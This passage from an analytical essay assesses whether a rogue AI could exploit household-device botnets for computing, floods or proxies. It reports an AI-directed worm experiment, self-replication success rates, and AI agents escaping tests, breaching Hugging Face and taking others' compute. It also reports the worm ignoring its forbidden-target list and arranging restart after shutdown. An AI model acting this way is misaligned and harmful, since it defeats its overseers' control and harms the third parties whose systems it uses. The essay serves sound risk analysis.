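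Network delay slows the boxes much more than limited bandwidth does. They pass along only about 10 kilobytes for each token, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits per second, enough to send that in a little over a thousandth of a second. But even a short message might take 50 milliseconds to travel between homes in different cities, so the fifteen messages needed for each token would take three-quarters of a second. The boxes also need a total of two and a half seconds to read their weights, which brings the time per token to over three seconds.

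Some newer models would run faster. Qwen3 30B-A3B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The boxes would still have to store all 15 GB, but they would read only a tenth of it at each step, and the time per token would fall to about one second. Most of that second would be delay that a faster processor could not shorten. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and at one token per second, 10,000 tokens would take nearly three hours.

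Two million boxes could form more than 130,000 such chains. The slowness of each chain would matter less for work that divides into separate jobs, such as reading through a large pile of stolen documents. On such work, the chains together could do about as much as 100 accelerators, a total that splitting the model does not increase. When each step depends on the one before, as in breaking into a defended network, a hundred thousand slow copies are a poor substitute for one fast copy.

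Petals, a project that Alexander Borzunov and colleagues launched in 2022, let volunteers pool their graphics cards over the internet to run models too large for any one card. It ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, at about one token per second, and later ran Llama 2, which has 70 billion, at up to six. One test used 14 servers in Europe and North America that belonged to private individuals and university labs. All had graphics cards, from the gaming-class RTX 3060 to workstation models, and internet connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. Each server could hold far more of the model than a TV box could, so the model was split across fewer machines.

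In September 2025 the open-source project Distributed Llama ran Qwen3 30B-A3B at 13 tokens per second on four Raspberry Pi 5s, small computers that cost about as much as a good TV box. This is the strongest result in favour of household devices as hosts, because their processors are of broadly the same kind. But each Pi had 8 GB of memory, nearly three times the memory speed of a TV box, and a cable to a switch next to it. The computers also split every layer between them, so they had to exchange results at least once in each of the model's 48 layers. Each exchange takes well under a millisecond between computers on the same desk. With a delay of 50 milliseconds between homes, the waiting alone would take 2.4 seconds per token.

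Devices also drop out. Suppose each one has a 1 per cent chance of failing while a chain is writing an answer. A chain of 15 boxes would then finish 86 per cent of its answers without interruption, while a chain of 500 cameras, each holding 30 MB, would finish fewer than 1 per cent. When a server failed, Petals found a replacement and fed it the earlier inputs again. This works, but it takes time and needs spare devices that already hold the missing piece of the model.

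### Training over the internet

An AI that wanted to improve itself or train a successor would have to train a model, which is harder than running one because it needs far more communication between machines. In the usual method, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. The machines then combine what they have learned and start the next round with identical weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a data centre do this several times a second. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that wants to show that training over the internet is practical, says internet connections are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre.

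Epoch AI calculated what would happen if someone ignored this difference. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 rounds to train. Over home connections of 60 megabits per second, exchanging the updates would take eight days per round, so the whole run would last 5,000 years. A model could have no more than about 600 million weights if each exchange had to take less than ten minutes.

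Researchers have found ways to train models with much less traffic between machines. A method called DiLoCo lets each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates with the others, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold and lowers the model's quality only slightly. Sending each number at lower precision cuts traffic further. Prime Intellect, an American company, used both techniques to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers at a time across three continents, each with eight H100s. The servers alternated between about 38 minutes of training and seven minutes of exchanging updates.

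The same goes for the other well-known projects, whose members contribute graphics cards or better. More than 800 machines took part in INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model of 32 billion weights. Most of the work was generating attempts at problems for a smaller group of machines to learn from, so the 800 didn't need to exchange updates constantly. Pluralis has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a volunteer network, splitting it between machines and compressing the data passed between them by up to a hundredfold. Templar, the largest network that Epoch AI examined at the end of 2025, reached about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That was nine times the nominal total for two million TV boxes, but only about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre.

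A fleet of boxes would have problems that none of these projects face. Training normally needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, many times more than running a model, because the machine has to store the weights, the corrections to them and a record of past corrections. With a gigabyte free, a TV box could train a model of about 60 million weights by itself, half the size of the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. A larger model would have to be split across several boxes. The boxes' slow processors would need less data per second to stay busy, which helps, but the boxes would still be short of memory.

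DiLoCo also works less well as the number of machines grows. Going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run on 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing for the same quality. Extending that extrapolation to two million machines, far more than anyone has tested, gives a factor of about 17.

If the fleet had enough memory and ran perfectly for 100 days, it would do 8.6 × 10^23 operations, or about 5 × 10^22 useful ones after dividing by 17. Training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, INTELLECT-1 gets around 98, about the same as a 1.5-billion-weight model from Alibaba that anybody can download. The original GPT-4 of 2023 gets about 126, and Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)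 report in *The Epoch Brief*. After 100 days of using two million boxes, the AI would therefore have a model about as good as one it could have downloaded for free and run on a single box.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about internet training in general. It thinks that training the largest models this way is probably feasible, and that bandwidth won't be the limit for some time because developers have barely begun to combine the known techniques. The scale of such projects grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, against fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that anyone could gather enough computing power outside the big data centres this decade, and household devices are a poor source of it.

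*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that governments may have to deal with: large companies linking their own data centres, and communities training models together over the internet. A rogue AI might find collaborators, willing or deceived, in these communities, and their GPUs would be much more useful to it than their televisions.

### Folding@home and cryptocurrency mining

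The best evidence of what home devices can do together comes from Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. In the spring of 2020, huge numbers of people joined to help with coronavirus research, and the network peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which Epoch AI notes was more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4.

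Folding@home had 24 times the nominal power of two million TV boxes, with fewer machines. Volunteers ran it on about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, according to the project's own account of the peak, which also gives a more conservative total of about 10^18 FLOP/s. Most home computers have several cores, so there were far fewer machines than cores. The GPUs supplied most of the computing power. The task also suited a scattered network, because scientists can divide protein simulations into pieces that run for hours without communicating.

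A botnet of gaming PCs would therefore be much more serious than a botnet of TV boxes. Two million PCs with an RTX 5090 each would have the nominal speed of 400,000 accelerators, 4,000 times that of the main example. Few PCs have a card that good, but even a tenth of that total would be formidable. Steinhardt's scenario relied on this kind of hardware, and researchers have built an experimental AI worm that ran its model on captured GPUs.

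Criminals with household botnets have also had a strong incentive to find out how much money the processors can earn, because cryptocurrency mining pays directly for computing. A mining machine repeats a calculation until it happens to find a valid answer, and it earns coins in proportion to its speed. The machines don't need to coordinate, and losing some of them does little harm, so if weak devices could earn much from computing, they would earn it from mining.

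Attempts to mine cryptocurrency with captured devices have earned very little. In 2014 the security company Symantec described Darlloz, a worm that had infected more than 31,000 machines, including routers, set-top boxes and cameras. By the end of that February its operator had mined 42,438 Dogecoins, then worth about $46, and 282 Mincoins, worth about $150. These coins came from the ordinary computers among the infected machines. Symantec saw no mining on the household devices, which generally lacked the memory and processing power for it.

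A version of Mirai with a Bitcoin miner appeared briefly in 2017. Robert Graham, a security researcher, used the speed of a typical camera processor to calculate that 2.5 million devices would earn about 25 cents a day in total. Bitcoin is an extreme case, because professional miners use chips that only mine. Their network has since become more than 200 times faster, so the same cameras would now do a far smaller share of the mining.

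Monero, which its developers designed for ordinary processors, was more promising. Avast estimated in 2018 that mining $1,000 worth in four days would take more than 15,000 hacked devices. At that rate, each device would earn about 1.7 cents a day, and two million would earn about $33,000 a day. That would rent about 550 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each, several times more than the devices' own processors could replace, so an AI with such a fleet would have done better to mine coins and rent GPUs than to run models on the devices. However, Avast sells protection against such attacks, and it made this projection when Monero's price was high. At the end of 2019, Monero also switched to a calculation that needs over 2 GB of memory to run at full speed, which rules out cameras and most cheap TV boxes.

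### Smaller models and better chips

These estimates are for today's devices and models, and both are changing in the AI's favour. Small models are improving very fast. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison may somewhat overstate how good the small models are, since their developers are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

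Even smaller models have also improved a lot. Epoch AI's data include Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025. It answered 61 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while GPT-4 managed 31 per cent in 2023. At 4 bits per weight, Hunyuan-4B takes up about 2 GB, so a TV box with 4 GB might just hold it and could run it at up to three tokens per second. But it scored only 52 per cent on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, on which the best models of the previous year scored well above 70. It seems to be strong in a few subjects and weak in others, as one would expect from tuning.

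The best open-weight models are still far too large for captured devices like these. Since January 2026 they have trailed the leading closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. One of the strongest it compared, Kimi K2.6, has about a trillion weights, which at 4 bits each would take up 500 GB, or the memory of some 500 TV boxes. A rogue AI that started out as a frontier model would have the same problem, and improvements in small models would help it only if it were willing to hand its work over to one.

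A capable attacker does not necessarily need much computing, either. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. If $1,000 of rented computing is enough to build such an attack, the shortage that a fleet of TV boxes might relieve is not very severe.

Hardware is improving too, as chipmakers increasingly add circuits for neural-network arithmetic, mostly so that cameras can recognise people and televisions can sharpen pictures. Rockchip's RV1106, a camera chip, does up to a trillion 8-bit operations per second. The same company's RK3588, which some expensive TV boxes use, does 6 trillion. In 2025 Qualcomm announced a chip for home internet gateways rated at 40 trillion.

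Two million gateways of that kind would nominally match about 40,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 400 times the main example, and would have been one of the largest AI clusters in the world in 2024. But AI circuits raise a fleet's nominal total much more than its usefulness. Two million of the Rockchip cameras would nominally match 1,000 H100s, yet each chip has at most 256 MB of memory. That is enough for face recognition and far too little for a large language model.

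Household devices would need more and faster memory to become good hosts. To run a model like Qwen3 30B-A3B without splitting it, a device needs at least 16 GB, about eight times what a typical TV box has. Generating ten tokens per second would take a memory speed of 15 GB per second, two or three times the present speed. The RK3588 chip already supports up to 32 GB and is fast enough, but cost is an obstacle. A maker of $40 streaming boxes has no reason to pay for memory that streaming doesn't need, and memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as data centres bought up the supply.

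A PlayStation 5 game console has 16 GB of fast memory and does about 10 trillion FLOP/s, 200 times as much as a TV box. Sony has sold more than 80 million of them, and two million would have the same nominal computing power as 20,000 accelerators. In 2007, volunteers' PlayStation 3s supplied much of the computing power for the distributed computing project Folding@home. But console makers let their machines run only approved software, largely to prevent piracy, and no large botnet of consoles is known. An AI that got past those restrictions would have a much better fleet than any criminal has had so far.

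For two million devices to equal even 1 per cent of the AI computing sold by the end of 2025, each would have to deliver 100 trillion usable FLOP/s. That is half the computing power of an RTX 5090 and 2,000 times that of a current TV box. The requirement rises each year as data centres expand. New chips would also take a long time to reach the devices that criminals capture, since people replace household electronics slowly and the old, cheap ones are usually the easiest to take over.

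## What experiments with self-spreading AI show about small devices

A household device that can't hold a large model might still be useful to an AI running elsewhere. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested this arrangement in a laboratory by building a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and letting a language model direct it. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing a few flaws stops them. In this worm, the model examined each target, chose an attack, and tried another if the first failed.

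### The worm experiment

The researchers released the worm into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a laboratory's servers. The network was built to resemble a company's, with 20 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows machines, five machines that stood for servers with GPUs, and four small devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and the worm had no human help. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

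The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that needs a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. When the worm captures a GPU server, it can install the model there to do the reasoning for copies on weaker machines. A copy on a camera sends the GPU server a description of what it has found, then carries out the instruction it receives. The camera adds almost no computing power, but the worm can reach more machines from the camera's position in the network.

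The small devices were among the easier targets. Over the 15 runs, the worm captured the printer 14 times, the gateway and the sensor 13 times each, and the camera 10 times, for a total of 50 captures in 60 chances (83 per cent). It captured the GPU servers about as often, in 56 of 65 chances, and the other 24 machines about 64 per cent of the time. These rates mostly reflect which flaws the researchers planted on each machine, so they don't establish whether real cameras are as easy to capture as real GPU servers.

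The experiment also tested the division of labour less directly than its design suggests. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network, about two for each run, whether or not the worm had captured a GPU server. All requests travelled back through the chain of copies to the first machine. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to the GPU servers, and it set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues' conclusion that such a worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power is plausible, but it combines two tests, and in neither did the worm's spread depend on GPUs it had captured itself.

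Conditions in the network also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known kind of flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could contact all the others. Home devices usually have at least a router shielding them. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a real attacker would want one. The camera and the printer were ordinary Linux systems on a server, so the experiment didn't test whether the worm's software would fit in a cheap camera's memory, though a camera that couldn't hold it could still relay traffic.

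The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Mirai captured thousands of times as many devices in under a day, using only a list of passwords. Running two GPUs for a week at $1 to $2 an hour each would cost about $340 to $670, or $15 to $29 for each machine the worm captured. At that price, capturing two million devices would cost at least $29 million, enough to rent the same amount of computing power as those devices provide for more than a decade.

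The estimate is crude, and a sensible attacker would avoid most of the expense, because a hundred thousand TV boxes of the same model have the same flaws. An AI would need to work out an attack on them only once. Reasoning about each machine separately is more useful against the varied machines in an office, which are also more likely to include a GPU.

The worm sometimes did things nobody had told it to do. It sometimes removed its next target from a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, and in two runs it arranged for its copies to restart if someone shut them down. The outer containment, which the worm couldn't reach, held throughout.

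One run, which the researchers left out of their results, supports Segerie's argument that a self-copying AI needs to survive in only one place. The researchers had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread very quickly. After 80 hours they shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again.

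### Copying a whole model

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the research group Palisade tested whether a model could install itself on a new machine. The researchers told models to break into a server through a simple flaw and set up a complete working copy of a model there. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' systems, so the researchers had them copy the largest Qwen model.

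| Model | Model copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
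| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused to take part. Refusals were common in some cases, with the largest Qwen model refusing 77 of 124 times. Excluding them makes sense here because a rogue AI trying to copy itself would not refuse. The rapid improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 suggests that today's stronger models would do better.

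A copy could also make further copies. In one demonstration, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared the three target machines, each with a different flaw, and told the model where to find them. In more controlled tests with the largest Qwen model, 9 per cent of attempts at the second step succeeded and 6 per cent at the third.

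Every machine in this chain had a data-centre GPU. The largest Qwen model needed two H100s and about 119 GB of storage, and the smaller ones needed one A100, an older Nvidia chip. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* states that few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck. Captured routers could help with the search because scanning takes little computing power, but a cheap rented server could also do this.

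Each step would be harder for a frontier-scale model. It would have to obtain its own weights, and it might also need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. A model with ten trillion weights would need about 42 times as much storage as the largest Qwen model in the test. Each copy in the experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. If copying time grew in proportion to size, the larger model would take 21 to 42 hours to copy.

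A rogue frontier model could lower these requirements by training a smaller model to imitate it or by using an existing one. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in the experiment when it installed Qwen. But the new copy would have Qwen's abilities, and the original would have to rely on it to pursue the same goals.

These experiments measured how well models could spread themselves when instructed to. The Palisade paper cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the success rate at self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in those tests.

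### Botnets that criminals have built or advertised

Criminals already use language models to write software for botnets of household devices. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the full source code of one such botnet, TuxBot. Its developer had asked a language model to write much of the code and had evidently not read all of it. Paganini notes in *TuxBot v3* (2026) that 61 source files still carried the model's warning that the code was only for education and authorised research.

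TuxBot was about 70 per cent functional. It could guess passwords, stay on a device and launch DDoS attacks, but most of its code for exploiting flaws in particular products did not work. Unit 42 repaired several broken features with a few requests to a language model and assumes the operators could do the same. The code also worked on 17 types of processor, so AI may help a small team or even one person handle the variety of household hardware.

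Unit 42 had TuxBot's code, found a control server online and detected six new samples in April 2026, which is good evidence that someone built the botnet. But Unit 42 gives no number of infected devices, so TuxBot may have captured very few. A person was in charge throughout, and the infected devices ran no AI. Cryptocurrency mining, the function that would have used the devices' processors, was only a placeholder in the code.

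The evidence for a botnet called Mycelium is much weaker. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) describes a single advertisement on an underground forum. The advertiser supplied no code or proof that the product worked. Morag's employer, the security company Flare, searched other underground sources and found nothing more about it. Flare sells monitoring of such forums, so it has a reason to find the advertisement important. Morag argues that every advertised feature is technically feasible, even if the whole offer is fake.

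The advertisement still indicates what a seller thought criminals would pay for. It describes a botnet that sorts captured machines by what they can contribute to AI work. In Morag's account, the botnet could give the most valuable jobs to machines with stolen access to a commercial model such as Claude, and bulk work such as spam to machines that run a model locally. Machines with only an ordinary processor might prepare data, scan networks or pass on traffic. Cameras and most TV boxes would be in this last group, and the laboratory worm used them in roughly this way.

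Another botnet, NadMesh, is better documented and targeted professional hardware. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* reports that the botnet's operators began spreading it widely in early July 2026. NadMesh scans cloud providers' address ranges and collects information about AI services, so its operators apparently expected to find more valuable AI resources in data centres than in homes.

### What AI agents have taken without permission

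In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment to get the answers, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI did not notice it for days.

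At Hugging Face, the models took login credentials for internal services and used them to move between groups of servers. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the models did not tamper with any public models or datasets. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that they had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. One internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

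The models also used someone else's computing power. Willison (2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, who told Reuters that a Modal customer had left a service open to the internet without a password. Anyone could use the service to run code on the customer's cloud machines, and the rogue agent did. The same kind of carelessness exposes household cameras, but in this case it gave the agent access to a professional cloud.

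The Chinese agent that Krueger mentions diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke out of a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software), but according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, it did not copy its weights. The published accounts of these three incidents don't mention any consumer devices.

Three incidents are a small sample, and companies may have kept others private. These agents also seem to have started on professional hardware, so the nearest useful resources were other servers and the credentials for them. An AI that had lost all access to data centres might try harder to use household devices.

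### Whether AI makes devices cheaper to capture

To capture a device, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes these two abilities and judges Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, a major advance in building exploits. For botnets, that matters more than finding more flaws would, because criminals already leave most known flaws in household devices unused.

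The cost of building an exploit is falling so low that it hardly matters if the exploit works on many devices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers gave GLM 5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and had it build attacks on the browser for about $1,000 each. If an exploit at that price worked on 100,000 identical TV boxes, it would cost one cent per box. A cheap TV box is probably an easier target than Firefox, and its owner may wait much longer for a fix.

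The laboratory worm could also exploit flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues included three machines with such flaws. Given published descriptions of the flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

These abilities soon become available in open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the longer attacks it matched those released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which had succeeded in 81 per cent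 of Palisade's attempts.

In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened a little since the summer, or the two organisations' tests may differ. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large improvements that closed models made in April.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap to use. One long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. The simulated networks, like most households, had no active defenders, so both models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

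Easier attacks would also help a rogue AI's competitors. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports a warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. If criminals can capture devices more easily, they will already have infected more of the vulnerable ones when a rogue AI arrives. The price of access to a botnet should also fall, which gives the AI less reason to build its own.

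Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Households are worse off than hospitals, which have staff to look after their computers. AI can help a manufacturer find and repair the flaws in a TV box, but only if the manufacturer still supports the box.

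## Traffic floods and borrowed home internet addresses

Criminals who control millions of cameras and TV boxes make money mainly from the devices' internet connections and make little use of the processors. They sell floods of junk traffic and rent out home internet addresses to people who want to hide their own. A rogue AI could use hijacked devices in the same ways, but it could also buy both services.

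### How a flood works

A website's internet connection has limited capacity, and its servers can answer only so many requests at once. A DDoS attack can fill the connection with traffic, so that most real visitors' requests get lost and the site becomes unreachable without anyone breaking into it. Other DDoS attacks overload the servers with requests that each take some work to answer.

Weak devices are good at flooding a target with traffic because sending meaningless data takes almost no memory or arithmetic. Upload speed matters much more, and a cheap TV box uses the same home connection as an expensive PC. The devices don't have to wait for one another, and losing a few thousand of them halfway through makes little difference.

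A flood is also harder to block when it comes from many sources. If all the traffic came from one server, the victim's internet provider could discard everything from that address. Cloudflare, which protects about a fifth of the web, traced one record flood to an average of about 17,000 networks at any moment (*Aisuru botnet*, 2025).

In its report on the first half of 2026, Cloudflare estimates that a traffic flood of 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, 100,000 megabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and one terabit per second (Tbps, a million megabits per second) strains even major internet infrastructure. At the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, these floods would take about two, 1,700 and 17,000 homes respectively.

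### Record floods since 2016

| Date | Peak | Duration or target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Over 0.6 Tbps | Brian Krebs's website (Mirai) | Antonakakis and colleagues |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 2.5 Tbps | A Minecraft game server | Cloudflare |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 2.6 Tbps | – | Cloudflare |
| October 2024 | 5.6 Tbps | – | Cloudflare |
| May 2025 | 7.3 Tbps | – | Cloudflare |
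| October 2025 | 29.7 Tbps | 69 seconds (Aisuru) | Cloudflare |
| November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | 35 seconds (Aisuru) | Cloudflare |

The figures from 2022 to May 2025 cover only attacks on Cloudflare's network, so other companies may have seen larger ones in some of those years. Most of these figures appear in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*.

Press accounts disagree about when the record DDoS attack occurred. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* places it in late December 2025, during a campaign called "The Night Before Christmas". Cloudflare (2026) dates it to November and attributes it to Aisuru. The Hacker News explains that the December campaign was separate and reached 24 Tbps. Cloudflare's reports up to October 2026 mention no flood larger than the November one.

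Peak attack volume has grown about fiftyfold since 2016, much more than the number of devices. If all of Mirai's 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each sent two or three megabits per second. Cloudflare's estimates of Aisuru's size range from 500,000 to 4 million machines, which would mean 8 to 63 megabits per second each. The higher rate is slightly above a typical home's upload speed, so the botnet was larger than 500,000, some of its machines had faster connections, or both. The faster machines may have included servers in public clouds, which Aisuru also infected.

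Faster home connections probably account for much of the growth. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that most of Aisuru's traffic was coming from devices on American providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. An attacker could gain capacity without capturing more devices if households upgraded to fibre.

Cloudflare stopped 130 traffic floods above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026). The number fell to 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare thinks the fall may reflect the police action against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, but the timing fits poorly because that action took place in March, immediately before the sixfold rise.

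Attackers also have sources of traffic other than household devices. In a reflection attack, they forge the victim's address as the sender of small queries to public servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. Cloudflare saw a shift towards this method in the first half of 2026. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that hijacked cloud servers have made floods more intense. But household botnets are still important. Mirai-type botnets produced 46.5 per cent of the flood traffic that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter.

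### What floods disrupt

The largest floods have often done less visible damage than smaller ones. Mirai's attack in 2016 forced Krebs's website offline. In May 2025 Aisuru hit the same site with 6.3 Tbps, about ten times as much, but Google was now protecting the site and blocked the attack, the largest it had handled until then. Cloudflare's systems stopped the 29.7 and 31.4 Tbps floods automatically. Its network has a capacity of 500 Tbps, so the record flood would have used about 6 per cent of it.

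Cloudflare sells protection against traffic floods, so it has an interest in making them sound frightening and its defences sound strong. But its claim to have absorbed the record attacks is believable, because a failure across the fifth of the web it serves would have been hard to hide.

KrebsOnSecurity reports that a traffic flood from the Rapper Bot botnet knocked X, formerly Twitter, offline in March 2025. The 2016 attack on Dyn affected many websites at once because they all depended on that one supplier. An attacker would probably cause wider disruption by targeting a poorly protected shared service than a famous website.

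Aisuru also harmed the networks it was sending from. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, told customers that outgoing floods above 1.5 Tbps had seriously affected several broadband providers, and that some had made router hardware fail. People whose own devices weren't infected lost service or had slower connections because Aisuru was using their neighbours' cameras to attack someone else (quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

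In the third quarter of 2026, 96 per cent of floods ended within ten minutes, though the longest Mirai-type attack lasted 49.7 hours. Cloudflare warns that even a brief flood can cause routing problems and application failures that take hours or days to fix. These disruptions cost companies money but do not give the attacker access to the victim's data or machines.

### Renting out home addresses

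To use a residential proxy, a customer sends a web request to a proxy company, which passes it to a TV box in, say, Chicago. The box fetches the page and sends it back along the same route. The website records the household's internet address instead of the customer's, so the visit appears to come from an ordinary home in Chicago.

Routing traffic through someone else's home internet address has legitimate uses, such as checking what prices a shop shows to customers in another country. It is also very useful to criminals, because websites are reluctant to block home addresses that real customers may be using. Anyone who traces an attack back to its apparent source finds a household that knows nothing about it. Google (2026) warns that these households' own traffic may then be flagged or blocked.

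Some TV boxes arrive with a proxy network's relay software already installed. Other devices get it from free apps, whose developers are paid to include it, and some owners agree to share their connection for payment. The relay software's developers often say they require the owner's consent, but a botnet operator can install it on thousands of captured devices and collect a commission for each.

Proxy companies resell one another's capacity under different brand names, so customers may not know whose devices they are using. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-detection company Synthient, compared one seller's addresses with those known to belong to Aisuru and found that they matched one to one.

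KrebsOnSecurity reported in October 2025 that Aisuru's operators had rebuilt their software to make renting out proxies easier. They had reason to avoid attention, since large internet providers had begun sharing lists of the servers that controlled the botnet, and American and European authorities were taking an interest. A proxy can earn money every day without disturbing anyone, whereas each flood creates a victim and often draws news coverage. Prosecutors say Rapper Bot's operators also tried to avoid police attention by never attacking KrebsOnSecurity, but police arrested a suspect.

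The shift from floods to proxies was only partial. Aisuru's record flood came the month after that report, and newer botnets offer both services. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that security researchers found attacking devices in the summer of 2026. It reuses Mirai's flooding code, but Yi Ping (Cara) Lin of the security company Fortinet considers its relay function arguably the most important part.

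AI companies' need for data has increased demand for proxies. Many websites limit automated visits or require a login, so companies that collect training data send their requests through home internet connections to look like ordinary readers. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of the proxy-tracking company Spur, says AI has given the proxy business a "veneer of legitimacy". In October 2025 Reddit sued several proxy companies, including Oxylabs, over the mass collection of its users' posts. Oxylabs replied that no company should claim to own public data.

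Nobody knows exactly how many homes are involved. Spur saw 250 million different residential proxy addresses in 90 days, but home addresses change often, so the number of devices must be far lower. Bright Data and Oxylabs, two of the largest proxy companies, dispute Spur's account of how fast they have grown. KrebsOnSecurity corrected an earlier set of Spur's figures that mixed home and non-home addresses.

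### Google's action against IPIDEA

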